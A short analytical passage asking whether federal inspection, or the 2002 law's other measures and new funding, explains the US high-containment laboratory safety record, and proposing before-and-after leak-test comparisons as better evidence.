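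It is impossible to say how much of the American containment record since 2003 is due to inspection. The 2002 law introduced compulsory registration, background checks and tighter security at the same time, and the government was also paying for new laboratories and more research. All four explanations are consistent with the absence of illness among the public in those years.

A comparison with uninspected American laboratories would help show whether inspection explains why containment has lasted. But when GAO surveyed 12 federal agencies for its 2007 report, none knew how many BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories the country had. Comparing countries is also difficult, because a government that rarely inspects laboratories may also be slow to find and report their accidents.

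Better evidence would come from comparing leak tests and filter scans from the same laboratories before and after federal inspections began. If a laboratory's barriers had been deteriorating and stopped once inspections began, inspection would be the most likely reason, unless the laboratory had also been rebuilt around then. Some laboratories may still have those records, but nobody has published such a comparison.
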